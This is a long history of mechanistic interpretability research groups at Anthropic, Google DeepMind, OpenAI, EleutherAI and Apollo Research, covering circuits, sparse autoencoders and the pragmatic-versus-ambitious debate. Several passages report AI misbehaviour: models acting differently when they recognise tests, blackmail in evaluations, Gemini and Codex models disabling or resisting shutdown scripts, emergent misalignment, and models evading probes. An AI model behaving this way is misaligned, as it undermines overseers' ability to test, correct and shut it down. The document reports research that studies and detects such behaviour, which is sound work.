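# The communities and institutions of mechanistic interpretability, 2020–2025

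## Chris Olah's team and its move from OpenAI to Anthropic

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The term also refers to a community of researchers, and its meaning has loosened as that community has grown. In 2020 the community was little more than Chris Olah's team at OpenAI. By 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had groups working on it, as did several nonprofits, a venture-funded startup and many universities. Much of their vocabulary and some of their staff came from Olah's team.

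### Features, circuits and an example

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. In a common design, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples towards values that give good outputs, which produces a working program that no engineer wrote. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal 2022 note, Olah compares the trained weights to a compiled binary, the machine code that a computer runs and a human can barely read. Reverse engineering a binary means recovering something like its source code. Neel Nanda, who worked on the team's early language-model papers and later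 went to Google DeepMind, gave the same analogy on the podcast AXRP in 2023, after calling the question of what the field is "annoyingly fuzzy".

The recovered source code would consist of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or a topic in a text. It is usually represented by a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction, and only sometimes by a single neuron. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a particular task.

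Researchers look for both with a few tools. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal activity to test whether they can read certain information from it. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, without anyone naming the features in advance. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or remove from a model's activity to change the model's behaviour.

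The best-known circuit in a language model continues "ABABA" with "B". The model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. In an early layer, one head records at each position which token came just before it, so every B is marked "preceded by A". In a later layer, another head, called the induction head, works from the final A. It finds positions marked "preceded by A" and copies the token there, which is B, raising the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this is a small algorithm rather than a table of memorised phrases, because it works for any A and B. They therefore test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memory of ordinary text doesn't help.

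Even this prominent example explains only part of the behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that a full causal account would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier B leads to the final prediction.

### The Circuits thread at OpenAI

Olah worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, where his group was called Clarity. In 2018 he began trying to explain individual neurons by their weights, and his colleagues Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended the work to larger circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online journal for interactive articles on machine learning. The team studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. Distill's introduction to the series called that number large but "still on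 a scale that a group effort could attack".

The article claimed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. It labelled all three claims speculative. The team had only anecdotal evidence for the third, but supported the first two with detailed study of individual neurons and weights. One family of neurons, for example, responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. The weights connecting simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer to one of these neurons form the shape of a curve, positive along the line and slightly negative or zero around it. To test their interpretation, the researchers set the weights of a network by hand in *Curve Circuits* (2021), following the algorithm they thought they had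 found. Its neurons responded to test curves much as those in the trained network did.

They also found a problem that would occupy them for years. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and his co-authors called this superposition. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so the network can save space by storing both in the same neurons with little confusion. But superposition makes the network harder to read, because it produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and his colleagues observed that when two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

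The word "mechanistic" comes from this period. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, then the dominant method in computer vision. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter to a classification. In a photograph of a dog, it might highlight the snout without showing what the network does with it. Researchers were also publishing doubts about whether such maps were reliable. The new term therefore marked a much greater difference in vision than in the study of language models, where people had been examining internal representations since about 2016.

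The Circuits thread ran until April 2021 and was also an experiment in publishing. It consisted of short articles, each on one circuit or one family of features, which was too little for an ordinary machine-learning paper. Experts from neighbouring fields could add critical comments, and anyone could join an open Slack channel to discuss the work and propose articles. Earlier authors decided which articles to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

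### The move to Anthropic and to language

In 2021 Olah left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to start Anthropic. Amodei recalls in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the founders made interpretability central to the company and focused it on language models. Olah, who had written *Zoom In* with Shan Carter and four others, co-wrote Anthropic's first interpretability papers, and Carter was a co-author on the team's papers by 2023.

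Distill was on hiatus by then, so the team built its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which took its name and interactive style from the earlier series. A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all large language models. The site publishes both long papers and short notes, and the team asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team also recorded *Transformer Circuit Videos*, informal talks for researchers at other institutions. Publishing this way is quick and allows the team to share small or negative results that no journal would want, but journal referees don't review the work before it appears.

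The first paper on the new site, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), studied toy transformers with at most two layers, built from attention heads alone. (GPT-3, the large model of the day, has 96 layers and alternates attention with layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers.) Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers read. This let the researchers rewrite the model as a sum of paths from input to output and study each path separately. Each head also splits into two independent parts, one that determines which earlier positions to draw on and one that determines what to copy from them. One-layer models turned out to contain little more than statistics about pairs and triples of tokens, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Induction heads appeared only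 in two-layer models, because they depend on a head in an earlier layer. The team had made little progress on MLP layers and called this "a major weakness of our work".

The follow-up in March 2022 tested a bigger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. The team measured this improvement as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, experiments that switch off one attention head at a time. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short phase early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same phase. When the team changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads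 from small attention-only models removed most of the effect, which gave Olsson and colleagues strong causal evidence for those models. They acknowledged in the abstract that their evidence for large models was correlational.

Other groups could take this up immediately because a two-layer transformer takes little compute to train. At ETH Zürich, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a simplified task and a modified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weight settings, found that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head, and showed that the time it takes to appear grows with the square of the context length. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) uses induction heads as its case study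 three times.

### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 and 2024

To get any further the team had to deal with superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose the smallest language model that they could not explain, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers assumed that the layer's activity **x** is approximately a sum of features:

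**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(**x**) is the strength of feature i on the current input, and **b** is a constant. There are more directions than neurons, so the equation alone has infinitely many solutions. The SAE narrows them down through sparsity. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active features, so only a few are active at once.

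The main SAE was trained on 8 billion samples of activity and turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as text. When the team replaced the layer's real activity with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer brings to its predictions. With an SAE of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised treating these figures with considerable caution, since some features may not be clean and each further percentage point is likely to need many more of them. There was also no single right number of features. The one base64 feature in a small SAE became three in a larger one, and one of the three responded to encoded strings that contain readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. As a control, the team trained an SAE on a version of the model with shuffled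 weights. Apart from features for single tokens, it found little that anyone could interpret.

Researchers outside Anthropic had developed the method at the same time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported that their features were on average easier to interpret than neurons, and the Anthropic paper credits their work as independent. By April 2024, Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, writing up research by other groups.

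Those updates contain the only firm headcount for the team, which had 17 people in April 2024 and had hired 10 during 2023. The team guessed that there were "perhaps 50" full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, which would put about a third of them at Anthropic, though the total depends on whom one counts.

In May 2024 the team extended its work to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then medium-sized in Anthropic's range. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Many features responded to the same concept in different languages, and some also responded to images of it. The features worked as steering vectors too. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei guesses that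 even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 34 million features would cover at most a few per cent of them. The team published the paper on its own site, and Templeton and colleagues (2026) posted it as a preprint two years later.

The method spread quickly, mostly to smaller models. Anthropic's April 2024 update describes work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who used SAE features to trace circuits in an open-weight Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Human raters found those features easier to interpret than neurons, and the researchers reduced a bias in the model by deleting some of the features.

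### Circuit tracing and the 2027 target

A dictionary of features doesn't show how the features interact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) described a way to find out. The researchers built a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder, which is easier to interpret, replaces the MLP layers. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder imitates how the layer turns its input into its output, with few features active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, working outside Anthropic, had proposed using transcoders to study circuits the year before. For a single prompt, the researchers could use the replacement model to compute an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to every later one and to the answer.

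The team developed the method on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates a feature for Texas before answering "Austin", so it does take the intermediate step. When writing verse, it chooses rhymes in advance. It also uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, a finding that the programmer Willison highlighted in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on the day of publication. The graph describes a replacement model, which could reach the right answer in a different way from the original. Researchers can test this by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Amodei adds that the team had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expects there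 are millions.

These results underlie the most quoted sentence of his essay, which gives Anthropic's goal as reaching "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The full ambition was a brain scan for AI, which he compared to an MRI and would bet on seeing within five to ten years. The 2027 goal coincides with his forecast that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he seems to have chosen the date more because of that forecast than because of the state of the science. His main evidence that the tools were becoming useful was an exercise in which a red team planted a flaw in a model and several blue teams searched for it. More than one succeeded, and some of those had made good use of interpretability. But the blue teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and a reliable detector would have to work without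 that information.

Anthropic has since been less specific. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, as it stood in January 2026, gives no target year. In it, Anthropic calls the circuit work a "stepping stone" towards a mechanistic understanding of neural networks and tells applicants that the first textbook is years away. This does not retract the goal, though a job advertisement would be an unlikely place to do so. With 2027 a few weeks away, the goal still has no public definition of "reliably" or "most". Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it is not clear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

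### Closed models and open tools

Doing this work inside a lab has clear advantages. Training an SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet requires access to the model's internal activity, which Anthropic does not give out, and training one with millions of features also takes a lot of computing power. The team works with the people who train the models, including on a project to make future architectures easier to interpret. Anthropic can also pay salaries that few universities could afford. The January 2026 job advertisement offers between $315,000 and $560,000 a year.

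The objection is that outsiders cannot repeat the results. The best argument for it comes from *Zoom In*, which treated claims about circuits as scientific because they are falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit can predict what will happen when its weights are edited. Any reader could test such predictions on InceptionV1, but only Anthropic can test them on Claude. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Amodei says that it hopes to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage" over competitors.

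The Transformer Circuits site offers PySvelte, code for interactive diagrams, and a description of Garcon, the team's system for examining large models. An open library for circuit tracing, *circuit-tracer*, is available on PyPI. It computes attribution graphs for models with ready-made transcoders, displays them in the same interface as the original papers, and lets users change features to test a circuit. Goodfire, a startup in which Anthropic has invested, built its own version of the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Using a known mechanism is sensible because the results can be compared with the right answer.

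I think this reply is half sufficient.

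## The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind could offer outsiders both open tools and a model to use them on, which is when such tools are most useful. Google keeps its Gemini models closed but publishes Gemma, a family of smaller open-weight models, and its mechanistic interpretability team can study both. OpenAI's team has worked mostly on closed models and lost leading members in 2021, when Olah's group left, and again in 2024. By December 2025, researchers at the two companies were publicly disagreeing about the goals of interpretability.

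### Gemma Scope

Tom McGrath founded DeepMind's team and later left to co-found Goodfire. Neel Nanda, who worked under Olah at Anthropic, now runs the DeepMind team. Google pays for the team, which says it is free to choose its own problems. Besides papers, the team publishes collections of short notes on experiments that were too small or too negative for a paper. Several of its projects come from MATS, a programme in which newcomers to AI safety do research under a mentor.

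In one of those collections, from April 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers said their two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the basic science of SAEs. That July they released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. It covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training the SAEs took about 15% of the compute that Google had spent on the 9-billion-parameter model, an amount few universities could have afforded. Using them takes little compute, so a student with one graphics card could download an SAE and examine the smallest model. Anyone could also type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia to see which features activated.

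The weaknesses were just as easy to see. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team pointed out that anyone who tries this with an arbitrary sentence will find features that don't match any clear explanation.

### Testing sparse autoencoders against probes

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so Smith and colleagues looked for another test. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, SAEs should already make something possible that simpler tools did not. They wanted a task they could state without interpretability terms, and chose detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, even when a jailbreak (wording designed to get round the model's refusals) disguises the request.

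They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the model's activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

The researchers trained probes on activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, using 4,046 prompts. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

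The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and passed the test on familiar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs' output also lacked some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on a Gemma Scope reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the model's actual activations.

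SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their data. In an early version of the test, an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes very well, and the researchers found that only their harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar flaws before training the final probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE, which complicates the comparison. But Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could expose such flaws too. They compared SAE probes with standard ones on a wide range of datasets, and the SAE probes did better only occasionally. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors of that paper, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

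Other results were more favourable. An Anthropic study of biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for SAEs, and researchers at Goodfire and the Japanese company Rakuten found them better at spotting personal information, though not when the text was only in English. It is also unclear why the SAEs failed on harmful intent. They may have missed the concept, or the model may not represent it as a small number of features, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by building artificial data whose true features they knew. SAEs recovered 9% of them. SAEs may do better or worse on real models, but the DeepMind team had no known set of true features to check its results against.

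Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but perform worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

One example of the former comes from two MATS researchers, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso. While using SAEs to study why models make things up, they came across features that respond to a person or thing only if the model can recall facts about it. Steering with these features could make a model invent facts when it would otherwise decline to answer, or decline to answer easy questions. Another example is the blue-team exercise that Amodei cited, in which the planted flaw was a hidden goal. Nanda told the careers organisation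 80,000 Hours that one team with an SAE won so quickly that its New York member had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. His team cautions that the contestants had a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

Probes also appeal to companies because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model such as Gemini. In early 2025 Google DeepMind began hiring for a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, to make models in production safer by using their internals. Nanda points out that the near-perfect score above is a poor guide to how well such probes will hold up, because attackers had not yet had much chance to try to fool them.

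### The pragmatic turn

At the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team broadened its earlier change of direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues gave up near-complete reverse engineering as their goal and urged other researchers to join them. They now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

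1. They choose a long-term goal, or "North Star", such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested.
2. They find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would convince them of progress towards that goal. For the example above, they could take a current model that behaves differently under test and try to suppress the difference.
3. They try the simplest methods first, including ordinary prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail.
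4. If they are exploring without a proxy task, they set a time limit, usually about two weeks, and then look for a task that would validate what they have found. They drop the project or change approach if they can't find one.

The validation has to make sense to someone who doesn't believe in the method. Showing that a vector built from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail counts for more than showing that an SAE feature looks like "awareness of being tested", which is weak evidence. The team also warns against relying too heavily on a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only catches models thinking "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

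Their main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activity on a prompt that implied a test with its activity on one that implied a real user. They used the difference as a steering vector for test awareness. When they subtracted it, the model was less inclined to treat the situation as a test, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. This single pair of prompts worked at least as well for the purpose as anything produced by years of work on SAEs.

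The case supports simple methods more clearly than it supports the rest of the procedure. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that the work began with curiosity about what would happen if the model treated the situation as real use. He also said that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not much help in reaching one. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out any blackmail, so his team had to experiment further to understand why. The 8% also has another possible explanation. The vector might contain a concept related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers think this is unlikely but say that anyone using the method should check for it.

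One of the researchers' own investigations required no access to the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when told that it took priority.

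### OpenAI after Olah's group

Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had worked on the Circuits thread, stayed at OpenAI when Olah and others left. Both co-authored the company's next large interpretability project, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, which Steven Bills and colleagues published in May 2023. The project used GPT-4 to do what the Circuits researchers had done by hand. Given passages marked with a neuron's activations, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Using only that explanation, it then predicted the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

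The team used this method to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an old open-weight model. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or better. Polysemantic neurons are one likely reason, since no short phrase can describe them. The scoring method proved more useful than the explanations. Smith and colleagues, for example, used a version of it to grade the features in their SAEs.

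In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's compute. The team's programme included interpretability. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The group's SAE work appeared a few weeks later, in June 2024. Leo Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They kept only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, which let them set the sparsity directly, whereas Anthropic had penalised the total strength of the active features. When they replaced GPT-4's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so even a very large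 SAE left out much of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors. OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 and an online viewer for features of both models, but not the GPT-4 SAE or GPT-4 itself.

Several people behind these two projects left OpenAI. Leike went to Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists two others as co-authors, Jeff Wu at Anthropic and William Saunders at the evaluation group METR. Gao, Dan Mossing and Tom Dupré la Tour stayed at OpenAI and produced its main interpretability results of 2025.

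Researchers outside OpenAI had found that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, could start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In June 2025 Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour, Mossing and others at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and used an SAE to compare the model's activity before and after this training. One of the features that had grown stronger normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it improved a misaligned one. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. This fits Nanda's division of labour well, since nobody had known in advance to look for such a feature. In a MATS project under Nanda's team, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang prevented the misalignment without changing the data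 by removing the directions for unwanted concepts during training.

The other, much more ambitious result came in November 2025, when Gao, Mossing and colleagues trained small transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand could differ from zero. Circuits in an ordinary model are hard to separate because each neuron connects to thousands of others, but a neuron in these sparse models has only a few connections, which researchers can follow. In one task the model had to close a string of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. On a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally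 well. However, a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary one with the same ability.

### The ambitious reply

Gao replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, December 2025), and said he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives a little information, and the picture may mislead. Opening a proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. The doubt about the Sonnet experiment illustrates his point, because a fuller account of what the steering vector contains would settle it.

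He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from today's models, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. The DeepMind researchers expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. They want results within about ten years and put particular weight on the next two to five.

Gao and the DeepMind team both care about feedback but measure different things. Gao would test an explanation by replacing a model's real activity with activity predicted from the explanation and checking that the model still performs as well. He admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, and takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress. As evidence of progress, he compares his sparse models with a well-known 2022 circuit that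 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. The sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that this compares new, specially built models with an existing one. The DeepMind team would judge ambitious work, like all other work, by what it achieves on practical tasks. It sees no sign that the errors of SAEs are going away.

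A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether full understanding makes sense as a goal. A model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and a complete answer to even one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. When researchers switch off one component, others often compensate, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. If "full understanding" is reduced to "understanding robust enough to rely on", the commenter saw little difference between it and pragmatism. Gao plans to build up from small models, starting with an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, and concedes that complete understanding may be impossible.

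One problem for the pragmatists is that if developers use a probe's readings to decide how to train a model, they reward models that hide whatever the probe detects. Another commenter argued that deeper understanding should be harder to evade and would let developers correct a problem at its source. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both companies, objected to asking how research will be useful, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, a co-author of the SAE tests, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. In its post, the DeepMind team partly agrees with Ngo. It accepts that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and reports that its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is giving up, and says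 it is giving up on complete reverse engineering.

The evidence favours the pragmatists on finding a known concept in a current model. Nobody has tested whether partial understanding will be enough against a capable model that conceals its aims, and neither side's best results come close to that case. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat the two approaches as separate research orientations and list whether proxy tasks track what they stand for as one of the field's open problems.

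DeepMind kept working on SAEs after its change of direction. Three weeks after announcing the change, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which extended the collection to the newer Gemma 3 models and gave outside researchers better tools for exploratory work, where SAEs are useful. The December 2025 post remains the fullest public statement of the team's aims.

OpenAI's position is less settled. According to The Next Web, Johannes Heidecke, a safety head who co-wrote the paper on emergent misalignment, is the latest of several senior safety figures to leave or lose their posts in a reorganisation. The company disbanded Superalignment's successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months. It has also looked outside for expertise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring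 or partnering with Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata now works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire among four outside groups that began examining the company's models and safeguards that month.

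## Organisations outside the large labs: EleutherAI, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire

Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, three of the four groups that OpenAI let in, have studied the internals of models without belonging to a large AI company. So has EleutherAI, the oldest of these organisations, whose models many outside researchers used to learn. A team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind gets its salaries, computing power and models from its employer. The four independent organisations had to find these elsewhere, and their sources have affected what they study.

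### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat group on Discord. OpenAI had described GPT-3 but had not released the model, and the volunteers wanted to build an open equivalent. The group had no legal entity and paid no salaries, and it trained its models on computing power donated by Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters.

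Gao left for OpenAI, where he later worked on SAEs and sparse models, and the other founders, Leahy and Black, left to start a company called Conjecture. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit with paid staff, led by Stella Biderman. Its backers included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face.

EleutherAI made its main contribution to interpretability that April with Pythia, a family of language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained each size twice, once on its public text collection, the Pile, and once on a copy with the duplicates removed. Every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and all the models within each set were given the same text in the same order. EleutherAI also published 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Checkpoints were saved most often at the start,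 when a model changes fastest.

Researchers need snapshots from during training to see when a model develops a behaviour. Anthropic's researchers could watch induction heads form because they had snapshots of their own models, and Pythia let anyone do the same. Pythia's models were trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small model and a large one can't come from the training data. Because the text is public, researchers can also check whether a model was trained on a particular sentence, and so separate recall from reasoning. Biderman and her colleagues went back to a late checkpoint, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the rest of the training data, and measured a fall in the model's gender bias. Outside researchers can't run this kind of experiment on the cause of a behaviour when a model's data and checkpoints are secret.

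The smaller Pythia models also took little compute to study. Cunningham and colleagues used them for their SAE paper, and Marks's group used them for its work on circuits. But they were weak even in 2023 and were not trained as chat assistants, so they are of little use for studying deception or resistance to jailbreaks.

In 2024 EleutherAI's interpretability group, led by Nora Belrose, released SAEs for Pythia and Meta's Llama 3 8B, along with the code to train more. The code computes the model's activations as it trains an SAE, which avoids using a great deal of disk space to store them beforehand. The group also used open models to label features automatically. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

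Gonçalo Paulo and Belrose then used these tools to question whether SAE features are simply the model's own parts. If they were, separate training runs should find mostly the same ones. In January 2025 they reported that SAEs trained on the same data and the same part of Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting points, shared only about 30% of their 131,000 features. EleutherAI has since put much of its effort into open training data, including the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text released in June 2025.

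### Apollo Research

Lee Sharkey worked on SAEs at Conjecture before he, Marius Hobbhahn and others founded Apollo Research in London in May 2023. Apollo tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. It set up an interpretability team alongside its evaluators because it wanted tests of a model's internals to become a standard part of safety assessments. According to Apollo Research (2024), the interpretability researchers published three papers in their first year. One improved SAE training by judging an SAE on whether the model still gives the same output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's original activations.

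By the end of 2024, Apollo Research was dissatisfied with the field, including some methods it had helped to develop. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo observed that most interpretability research follows the directions of frontier AI companies. It argued that an organisation outside those companies should improve and attack the field's methods, and offered to be that organisation if a large funder would fund it. EleutherAI's SAEs fit Apollo's description of the field, since they used the recipe that OpenAI had just published.

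Apollo was in a poor position to take on the job alone. It relied on donations and on contracts with governments and frontier AI companies, and had enough money for about nine months. It had just gained nonprofit status in the United States and wanted donors who would each commit at least a million dollars a year, but had not found them. Its leaders were spending so much time on fundraising that their technical work suffered.

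A large philanthropic funder, which Apollo did not name, commissioned it to design a programme to support mechanistic interpretability. For that proposal, Sharkey gathered researchers to write a review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in January 2025. The review divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. It finds serious problems with the first step. SAEs leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and they describe what a network represents without showing how its weights compute it. The review is the fullest survey of the field's faults, and its 29 authors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two companies whose influence worried Apollo.

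Apollo's own answer to the first step was to split up the weights. An SAE works on a network's activity, which changes with every input, whereas the weights stay the same once training ends. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in January 2025. They treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for a set of components that add up to it:

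θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

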